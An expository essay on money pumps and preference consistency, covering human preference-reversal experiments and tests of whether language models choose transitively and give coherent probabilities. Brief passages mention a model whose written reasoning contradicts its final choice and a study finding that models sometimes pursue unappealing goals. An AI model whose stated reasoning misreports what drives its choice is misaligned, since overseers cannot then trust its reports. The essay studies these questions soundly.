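But a patient trader can also take money from people whose preferences aren't circular. Suppose a customer always prefers onion to pineapple but accepts the wrong offer 10% of the time. The trader offers her pineapple for her onion slice until she slips, which takes ten offers on average, and then sells the onion back to her. He makes two pence in about 11 offers, or 0.18 pence per offer, compared with 0.9 from the circular customer who accepts 90% of the time. A customer whose ranking changes from day to day would also lose money, paying for pineapple one day and onion another, although she gets what she wants each time. Waiting solves the trader's problem of q³, but the loss no longer shows that the customer's preferences are circular. To show that, he would have to look at which swaps she accepted and how often, as in any other test.

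### Pumping people in the laboratory

Experimenters who have tried to money-pump people have mostly relied on preference reversal, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet she rejected. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic first reported it in 1971, and recorded an interview with a student who did this. Bet A gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise he lost 150. Bet B gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400, and otherwise he lost 100. On average, A is worth 385 points and B is worth 386. He chose B three times, but his latest prices were 550 points for A and 400 for B.

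Lichtenstein sold him A for 550 points, swapped it for B, and bought B back for 401, which left her 149 points ahead. Before she finished the first round, he noticed that he was losing. He agreed that his answers didn't fit together, but he had trouble deciding what to change. He said that pricing A below 400 would be "just to make myself look rational", because the bet was worth more to him than that. He also said he would still be happier playing B.

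*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes experiments that did this with real money. In 1985 Joyce Berg and co-authors asked people to choose between the bets in six pairs and to price every bet. They told participants that the experimenter could make any transaction that fitted their answers, but didn't mention a money pump. The experimenter then put each participant through one round of trades for every pair she had reversed, and each round cost her the difference between her two prices. Everyone then repeated the whole task. The table compares these participants with others who did the task without the trades.

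| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

A typical round cost a participant about $3 at first, a large sum for bets worth between $1 and $4 on average. But the participants who were pumped still reversed an average of 1.6 out of six pairs in the second run, about as many as the others.

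Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, used a simpler design and got much stronger results. They showed each person one pair of bets at a time and asked which she preferred and what a fair price for each would be. If her answers were inconsistent, they ran one round of trades for real money, then asked her about the same pair again. They repeated this until her answers agreed, then moved on to a new pair.

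On the first pair, 29 of the 83 participants reversed their preferences. They stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds, so the experimenters completed only about 49 rounds in total. Only five of the 29 reversed again on the second pair, and none did on the third. The pump worked on a minority of people, and only briefly, even though the experimenters could dictate the trades and repeat them as often as they liked.

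The experiments also leave open what the trader was exploiting. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman set a sum of money for each pair of bets, and asked people to choose between the two bets and between each bet and the sum. In about half of the reversals, 620 cases, the sum fell between the person's two prices. In 65.5% of these, people chose the money over either bet, although they had priced the long shot higher than that sum. In only 10% did people's choices form a circle. So in most cases a trader who offered only choices, and never asked for a price, would have found nothing to exploit. The reversals do show that no single ranking accounts for both the prices and the choices, but the reason was usually that people overpriced the long shot compared with how they chose.

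Choices alone can form circles too. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked people to choose between two bets and a sum of money, two options at a time. Of 1,856 sets of three choices, 13.9% formed a circle in the direction the researchers had predicted, and 2.9% formed the opposite circle. Random errors are unlikely to produce such a large difference. But in later experiments the predicted circles were less common when the layout made it harder to compare the bets' outcomes, so a trader might need to control how people see his offers.

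### Why do people stop?

Chu and Chu's participants may have become consistent, or they may only have learned which answers lost them money. To avoid the losses, a participant only has to remember never to price the bet she rejects above the one she chooses. She can do this without changing her mind about either bet, as the student could have done by pricing Bet A at 399 points.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, find it unsurprising that people learn to avoid a loss that comes within minutes of their answers, but more interesting that the lesson carries over to new tasks. In a 2003 study by Todd Cherry and co-authors, people who had been through a money pump also reversed their preferences less often in hypothetical choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where no trader could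 take their money, mainly by lowering their price for the long shot. Cherry and Jason Shogren (2007) later got similar results by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples, so people can learn the lesson without losing anything. Both real and hypothetical pumps also tended to lower people's prices for other unlikely prizes.

The lower prices look like the correction of a mistake if people originally overpriced long shots, as Tversky and his co-authors found, but they could also come from a general wariness of long shots, which could be a new attitude to risk. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could ask participants to choose between the long shot and various sums of money, before and after the pump. Suppose a participant prices the long shot at $5 before the pump and $3 afterwards. If she takes $4 over the bet both times, she has probably corrected her price. If she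 takes the bet over $4 both times, she is probably quoting a low price to avoid being pumped again. If she switches from the bet to the $4, her preference has changed.

Loomes and colleagues also ran markets in which people traded repeatedly without being money-pumped. The gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decline. So people don't seem to learn to avoid preference reversals from ordinary trading, as Chu and Chu's participants quickly did when they were money-pumped.

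### Staying safe without being consistent

An agent can also be inconsistent and lose nothing. Loomes and colleagues note that in everyday life people usually meet obvious money pumps only in confidence tricks, and probably protect themselves more by simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, than by having consistent preferences.

A pizza customer who prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion can avoid paying to end up where she started by refusing to take back any slice she has given up. She starts with mushroom, pays a penny for pineapple, and pays another for onion. When the seller offers mushroom again, she refuses, although she would take it over onion if she hadn't already given it up. No ranking of the three slices fits her choices, because whether she takes mushroom over onion depends on what she held before.

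This customer's safety might be a fluke of her rule, or it might require her to miss good deals. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) study the general case. They define invulnerability to money pumps and add a requirement, maximal opportunism, meant to exclude agents who stay safe by passing up gains. They show that an agent can meet both requirements without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions. Deriving a single ranking from maximal opportunism takes two further conditions. Their derivation also yields the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two gambles shouldn't depend on events in which both give the same result.

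This is compatible with the claim in the essay *Money pumping* that agents are vulnerable only to the extent that they depart from the axioms of expected utility. Perhaps every agent who can be pumped departs from the axioms, but some agents depart from them and still can't be pumped, so a trader's failure to pump an agent doesn't prove that the agent is consistent.

A trader could instead present all the trades at once, so that the agent has no time to look ahead or change her mind. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that this version faces objections parallel to those against offering the trades in sequence. In both versions, he says, an agent can avoid exploitation while keeping the irrational preferences that expose her to it.

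### Violations that nobody can predict

Yudkowsky's argument about highly optimised agents also depends on prediction. He makes it in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. He first claims that inconsistent agents do things that leave them plainly worse off, and illustrates this with the taxi rider and the Allais paradox.

Suppose a switch is set to give a person a 10% chance of $1 million, and she pays a penny to change it to a 9% chance of $5 million. The experimenter then rolls a ten-sided die. Unless it shows a 9, she wins nothing, whichever way the switch is set. If it shows a 9, the switch now gives her a 90% chance of $5 million, and she pays another penny to return it to the original setting, which now guarantees $1 million. Whatever the die shows, she would have been better off leaving the switch alone.

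Yudkowsky then argues that strong optimisation will remove such behaviour if a better alternative takes little computation to find. The agent or its programmers may notice the waste and correct it, or a training process may reward less wasteful behaviour. Each of these corrections requires only a way to detect the lost money, not a theory of rationality.

He concludes only that humans won't be able to predict any specific, large inconsistency in such an agent in advance. If we could work out with little computation that the agent was going to waste something important, the agent could work this out too, and avoid it. He doesn't claim that the agent will be perfectly consistent, because that would take too much computation. For example, it might give a difficult theorem a probability of 30%, but give 40% to the theorem together with a lemma that helps to prove it, because the lemma made the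 theorem seem more plausible. These probabilities are inconsistent, because the theorem alone can't be less likely than the theorem and the lemma together.

The entry lists several ways the argument could fail. Some violations may be predictable but so harmless that they aren't worth removing. The process that produces an agent may fail to detect one kind of inconsistency, and the agent may tolerate that inconsistency. Someone might build a powerful agent by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of computing power and preventing it from improving itself. There may also be a better way to make decisions that looks inconsistent by our standards. Yudkowsky therefore warns against making the safety of an AI system depend on its being consistent.

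Even if the argument succeeds, an agent may have many violations that nobody can predict. Suppose an agent ranks twenty options but departs from its ranking on one menu in a thousand, and nobody can tell which ones. It would depart on about 1,049 of the 1,048,555 possible menus. No trader could plan a trade that relied on any particular departure, but an observer who recorded the agent's choices from 3,000 random menus would have a 95% chance of recording at least one. She could then look back for any clash with its other choices, as economists do when they check a shopping record for GARP. Similarly, if a person flips a coin for every choice, nobody can name his next violation in advance, although everyone can predict that he will contradict himself often.

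The entry acknowledges that treating an agent as if it were consistent goes a step further than being unable to predict its violations. That step seems reasonable for someone deciding whether to offer the agent circular taxi rides, but much less reasonable for someone inferring its preferences from a few choices, since any of them might be an unpredictable mistake.

Other critics think the argument is little help in understanding real agents, even if its conclusion is true. Ngo and Shah object that any behaviour fits some ranking of whole histories. Grace answers Shah by distinguishing an agent that looks consistent from one that is consistent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a $5 gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one.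 An observer can always say that it wanted this sequence of deals. But if it actually wants a good membership and wants to save money, both it and the people who built it have a reason to change its behaviour.

Grace concludes that inconsistent agents face real pressure to become more consistent, but she doesn't claim to know how strong it is. She notes that people still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She also doubts that the argument applies directly to a creature with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, though its makers might still want to correct behaviour that wastes their money.

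## What can consistency tests of language models establish?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To test its choices, an experimenter can describe two options in a prompt and ask for a one-letter answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that if people let a model choose for them, and it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, a trader could use those choices to take their money.

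### Limits that fall away

Language models can answer far more questions than any volunteer could. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) collected 365,100 answers for *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Even so, nobody could test every menu for a long list of options, because forty options form about a trillion menus.

An experimenter can also ask each question in a fresh session, where the model has no access to its earlier answers. People who face the same choice dozens of times get tired, copy what they said before or learn what they like, but a model can't do so across separate sessions.

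She can often read choice probabilities directly too. Before a model writes a token, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If only the labels A and B have any real chance, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T)),

where the gap is A's score minus B's, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the output more or less random. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.85 gives A a probability of 70%. With a customer who took onion 70% of the time, the experimenter needed about 37 repetitions just to show that she took it more than half the time. With a model, one prompt gives the 70% itself, and Wasson and colleagues note that the same prompt gives the same figure every time.

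This doesn't work for models whose developers don't release these probabilities. Wasson and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude models for this reason. For such models, Buchanan and Foster asked the same question repeatedly and counted the answers, which brings back sampling error.

The probabilities also depend on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap of 0.85 gives A about 85% instead of 70%. A model can therefore satisfy the mixture condition at one temperature and violate it at another. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model chooses onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion with probability 0.6 each. The sum is 1.8, which satisfies the condition. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability rises to 0.69 and the sum to 2.08, which violates it. The model fails weak stochastic transitivity at both temperatures, because the temperature never changes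 which option is more likely.

### What varies instead

An experimenter has to change the prompt to find out how stable a model's choices are, because repeating it exactly teaches her nothing new. But models respond to changes that should make no difference. Many tend to choose whichever option comes first. Andrews and Sarkar found that a model's forecasts became less coherent when they added the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way".

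Andrews reports a 2025 study by Wen, which found that models satisfied GARP much less often when given roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert".

The version of the model also matters. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are public, and rerun a test years later. With other models, the experimenter depends on the company that runs them. Buchanan and Foster reached one of their models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, through an address ending in "latest", which the company can redirect to a newer model.

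Finally, a model may choose differently if it writes out some reasoning before it answers.

Whether a model is consistent again depends on how we describe the options. Rubinstein and Salant imagined a man who prefers whichever file is on top of the pile, and some models choose in much the same way. A model that always takes the first option is consistent if "portfolio X, listed first" and "portfolio X, listed second" are different options, but if they are the same option, it contradicts itself whenever the experimenter swaps the order.

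### Tests without an answer key

Most tests of language models compare their answers with correct ones, but a question such as how much rice to buy has no correct answer. Isaiah Andrews, an economist at MIT, argues that axioms can take the place of an answer key. An experimenter can invent any number of budgets, record what the model buys and check whether the purchases satisfy GARP, without deciding what it should have bought. Andrews also suggests training models with a penalty of 1 minus the CCEI, and using a second model to invent budgets that are likely to expose inconsistencies in the first model's choices.

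To decide which prompts belong together, Andrews proposes that the experimenter fix a role for each batch of questions and expect consistency only within that role. Contradictory answers to two wordings of the same problem still count against the model. In effect, he treats the role, but not the wording, as part of the option. That seems sensible for most uses, because someone who rephrases a question usually still wants the same thing. But it is a judgement about what should matter, like Broome's judgement about Maurice and the Alps.

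Andrews warns that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible aims. A model can also pass the tests without comparing its options. If it always spends half its money on rice and half on beans, its purchases maximise √(rice × beans) whatever budgets it is given, so it satisfies GARP and the training penalty would be zero.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), an early study that attracted attention, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. According to Andrews, its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's in comparable experiments. But each task had relatively few budgets and only two goods, so these scores couldn't show whether the model avoided the longer circles that the weak axiom misses. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and the result doesn't show how consistent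 the models that replaced it are.

### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested transitivity more directly. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. For example, one portfolio had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another had 12% and 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

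The experimenters showed every pair in both orders and averaged the gap between the two options' scores across the orders, so that any fixed bonus for coming first would cancel out. They then counted how often the model favoured portfolio a over c when it favoured a over b and b over c. Flipping a coin for each pair would give a score of about 0.5. The table gives these transitivity scores and the results of two other tests, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

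| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Adding a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
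| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Buchanan and Foster had to estimate Claude's probabilities from repeated answers, so some of its apparent circular preferences may be sampling error on pairs where it was close to indifferent.

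In the second test, both options were the same portfolio. A model scored 1 if it gave each label half the probability, 0.5 if it split the probability 75 to 25, and 0 if it always picked the same label. Most models scored close to 0. All seven open-weight models except Gemma 4 favoured the first option.

Buchanan and Foster say that this bias has no economic consequence, because models show it only when the portfolios are identical. But their statistical model treats the bias as a constant that applies to every menu, and a constant bias would be very large. Qwen 3 14B's result implies a gap of about 7.6 between the scores of two identical portfolios, while an extra percentage point of expected return raised a portfolio's score by only 0.63. Coming first would then be worth about 12 percentage points of return, when the returns on offer ranged only from 2% to 18%. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, which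 did best on this test, it would be worth about 8 points. The bias may be much smaller between different portfolios, but then the statistical model is wrong to treat it as constant.

The third test added a portfolio that was worse than the other two on both return and risk. If a model had a fixed ranking, or a mixture of rankings, that always put the new portfolio last, adding it would not change how often the model chose each of the other two. But the odds of choosing one over the other changed a lot. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in these odds, which would move a 60% chance of choosing a over b to 82% or 33%. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change.

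Buchanan and Foster conclude that models have fairly stable rankings, although the strength of their preferences is unstable. That fits the results for pairs. But when a preference is weak, a change in its strength can reverse it, as in the drop from 60% to 33%. An experimenter who has tested only pairs therefore can't assume that a model will keep the same ranking when it chooses from three options.

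### Five models compare wrongs

Wasson and colleagues got much less encouraging results with moral judgements. They showed models two short descriptions of bad behaviour and asked which was worse. In one pair, the first description has a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and the second has the US ambassador joking in Britain about how stupid Americans are. Each behaviour violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not harming others physically. The researchers wrote out all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave twelve sets of choices for each model.

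The five models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, and all answered without reasoning. Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and 13 satisfied the mixture condition. Only 8 fitted a ranking that the model followed with at least 90% probability on every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets satisfying weak stochastic transitivity.

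Wasson and colleagues describe this structure as partial and unstable, but it is far more than chance would produce. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to choose from 21 pairs, or 0.24%, fit a ranking, so 60 sets of coin flips would probably have included none that did. At least 23 of the sets satisfied weak stochastic transitivity but not the mixture condition. Like the second adviser, the models may have had one ranking and made more errors on some pairs than on others.

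The order of the options is a more serious problem. In 26 of the 30 cases where the same model judged the same descriptions in both orders, reversing the order changed the ranking or changed which choices broke transitivity. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other.

A strong preference for the first option can even produce a perfect ranking. Suppose a model always picks the first topping in a pair, and the experimenter lists every pair in the order onion, pineapple, mushroom. The model's choices then fit that ranking. If she reverses every pair, its choices fit the opposite ranking. Both sets of choices pass the test for transitivity, though the model has no preference between toppings. Grok's ranking almost completely reversed, so its apparent moral ranking in that set may have been mostly an effect of position.

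### Does averaging find a ranking or create one?

After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve probabilities for every pair, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition. All four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad. Yet none of Gemini's twelve sets had satisfied the mixture condition on its own. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match any of the rankings from the separate sets.

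Suppose a model takes the first option 90% of the time, and the experimenter shows onion before pineapple, pineapple before mushroom, and mushroom before onion. The model's choices form a strong cycle, and reversing each pair produces the opposite cycle. Averaged over both orders, every probability is exactly 0.5, so the model looks indifferent and consistent.

Wasson and colleagues point out that if several sets of probabilities satisfy the mixture condition, their average must also satisfy it, and that the average may satisfy it even when the sets don't. For weak stochastic transitivity, averaging can turn a pass into a failure as well as a failure into a pass.

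Buchanan and Foster averaged over the two orders before they tested transitivity. Their high scores may be the same kind of artefact, depending on how position affects the scores. Suppose a model gives each portfolio a stable value and adds a fixed bonus to whichever comes first. The bonus can make choices in a single order look circular, but averaging removes it and recovers the stable values. If the bonus instead depends on which portfolios the model is comparing, the average may describe a ranking that the model doesn't follow in either order.

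An experimenter could check this with data like Buchanan and Foster's. For each pair, she would subtract the second-listed option's score from the first-listed option's score in each order, then add the two differences. The two portfolios' values cancel, leaving twice the bonus. If the result is about the same for every pair, averaging is a reasonable correction.

The two studies also differ in ways that make them less contradictory than they look. Wasson and colleagues averaged over two orders and six levels of severity, with different descriptions at each level. Disloyalty was the ambassador's joke at one level and a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rivals at another. It is hard to see why one ranking should cover both, and the averages don't show how much of the artefact came from order alone.

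They were also much stricter. A set passed only if all 35 groups of three principles passed, while Buchanan and Foster reported the share of groups that passed. If the groups were independent, a model with a 98.5% chance of passing each one would pass all 35 only 59% of the time, about the share of sets that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. The groups overlap, so this comparison is rough, but a failed set may contain only one or two circles.

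The right measure depends on what someone wants to predict. The average over both orders may poorly predict the answer a person gets when they ask a model a question in only one order. But a company can rely on the average if it asks every question in both orders and combines the answers.

### Answering after reasoning

Neither study allowed the models to reason before answering. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models against the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity requires that if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, across different sizes and developers.

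Some of the improvement may reflect better arithmetic rather than more stable preferences. In the tests of independence and continuity, Tak and colleagues told the models to make as much money as possible. One question offered a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, with odds that changed from prompt to prompt. A model given this instruction only has to calculate which option is worth more on average. At least some of the questions on completeness and transitivity included no such instruction, so those come closer to testing the model's own preferences.

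Tak and colleagues conclude that models which don't reason often fail even basic requirements of rationality, which seems to conflict with Buchanan and Foster's results. One reason for the difference is that Tak and colleagues count a model as violating completeness if it changes its answer when the options swap places, while Buchanan and Foster cancel out the effect of position before they test for transitivity.

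A model's written reasoning doesn't always match its choice. When Tak and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3 4B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

They also asked Qwen3 4B to act as if it were afraid. It then refused nearly every gamble, although without this instruction it had chosen whichever option paid more on average. Its overall compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. So one model can show two different sets of preferences under two prompts and be fairly consistent under each. This supports Andrews's advice to test one role at a time, but it also means the results describe the model only in that role.

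Reasoning also makes choice probabilities harder to measure, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning the model writes first, which may differ each time. The experimenter has to let the model reason many times and count its answers. If it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.7 each, she again needs about 400 repetitions of each pair to show that it violates the mixture condition, though she can run each repetition in a fresh session.

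### Utility functions fitted to choices

Some researchers fit a utility function to a model's choices to study what the model seems to value. Andrews reports that Mazeika and co-authors (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility and sometimes pursue unappealing goals. He adds that the strength of this finding is disputed. In *Incoherent values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied the details of the options and found substantial incoherence.

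A fitted utility function can hide inconsistency, because a best-fitting function can be found for any choices, even circular ones. The quality of the fit therefore matters, but it doesn't show whether the choices are transitive. Buchanan and Foster fitted a simple formula to the portfolio choices, in which utility is the expected return minus a penalty for risk. It explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' scores, after averaging over order. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's choices were perfectly transitive, even though a related measure of fit was only 0.43. Its ranking may follow some other formula.

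### Guaranteed betting losses

Andrews and Sarkar tested newer models than the other studies did, but they tested probabilities instead of preferences. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall within a certain range. They measured inconsistency using Dutch books, which are sets of bets at the model's stated probabilities that make a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities fit some probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book exists.

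In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The combined probability should have been their sum, 0.7833. A trader could buy bets on the two narrow ranges from the model and sell it a bet on the combined range. Wherever the return fell, the payouts would cancel, and the trader would keep the difference in price. With a third of a unit on each bet, the trader would make 0.0111.

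The measure is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee for each unit staked. Like the trader in the money pump index, this one is imaginary, since nobody offered the models any bets. The fifteen models were:

- OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, and its GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5
- Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 3.2.

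The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, which dates from August 2025, was more coherent on this test than newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. More coherent models tended to forecast more accurately, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is always certain that every stock will rise by 150% is perfectly coherent.

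Noise explains very little of the inconsistency here, though experimenters have to consider it when they test people. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the same questions five times, 95% of its answers were identical every time, and averaging the five answers only modestly reduced the guaranteed profit from its contradictory forecasts.

In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, adding a remark such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" to the prompt raised the profit, in some cases tenfold. Mentioning a gut feeling that the probability was about 70% had one of the largest effects. But when the researchers put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero. So the same model, with the same information, could be nearly coherent or clearly incoherent depending on whether the questions were in one prompt.

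Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper studied preferences as well as probabilities in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025). According to Andrews, they showed that a trader could use a money pump to exploit models' circular preferences, and they proposed correcting the models' answers afterwards. This correction may protect the owner's money, but a later test would measure the model and the correction together.

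### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are inconsistent because of how they work, so better training can't fix the problem. A language model chooses the most likely next words, or picks words at random according to how likely they are, whereas an agent chooses the option it expects to satisfy its desires best. Goldstein claims that choosing words by their likelihood must produce probabilities open to a Dutch book and preferences open to a money pump.

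His argument assumes that an ideally rational model would be semantically coherent, meaning that the probability it gives an answer reflects how likely the answer is to be true. For example, it should answer "yes" to "Is A true?" with the same probability as "no" to "Is A not true?". He also assumes that the model is uncertain about some claims, including claims about which option is better.

In one of his examples, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". These probabilities are coherent if A and B can't both be true. But if the model always gives the more likely answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B". If it instead picks each answer at random with these probabilities, in separate sessions, its three answers will be logically inconsistent about 42% of the time.

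The same thing could happen with preferences. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of the first adviser's three rankings being right. It then assigns a probability of 2/3 to each of "a is better than b", "b is better than c" and "c is better than a". If it always gives the more probable answer, its choices go in a circle, although its probabilities are coherent.

This doesn't happen for every kind of uncertainty. If the model gives one ranking a probability above one half, the more likely answer to every question agrees with that ranking, so a model that always picks the more likely answer makes transitive choices. If it instead samples its answers according to their probabilities, some will still form circles. With a 90% chance of a-b-c and a 10% chance of the reverse, three separate answers form a circle 9% of the time. But that rate is compatible with the mixture condition,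 so a test that allows for variable choices would not count those circles as evidence of circular preferences.

Goldstein's first assumption also seems too strong for a model trained to choose. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B so that the gap between two portfolios' scores followed a utility function chosen in advance, and its later choices matched that function closely. If the gap always has the same sign as the difference in utility, the likelier answer is always the better option, and no circle can occur. A probability of 70% for "A" then reflects how much better A is, not how likely it is that A is better. Goldstein would say that such a model isn't semantically coherent. He accepts that, for anyone who rejects the assumption, his result becomes the conditional claim that a model can have coherent outputs only if its token probabilities violate semantic coherence in a particular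 way, perhaps making it less accurate. But someone who only wants a model to choose portfolios consistently may not mind the loss of accuracy.

He also considers whether a model might have coherent probabilities inside it even if its answers are incoherent. He argues that these wouldn't be beliefs in the usual sense, because beliefs combine with desires to produce action, while the model's internal probabilities produce words directly.

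The most important objection for testing is that Goldstein's results apply mainly when a model answers each question in a new session. Within one conversation, the model has access to its earlier answers and can stay consistent with them, so Goldstein distinguishes the agent that might exist during a conversation from the underlying model. Andrews and Sarkar's result from putting all 14 questions in one prompt fits this distinction.

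If each conversation is a separate agent, contradictory answers from a thousand fresh sessions don't prove that any agent is inconsistent, just as contradictory answers from a thousand people wouldn't prove that any one of them is. To test a single agent, the experimenter has to ask all her questions in one conversation, where the model can repeat its earlier answers. Tests on people have the same problem, because people can remember what they said before.
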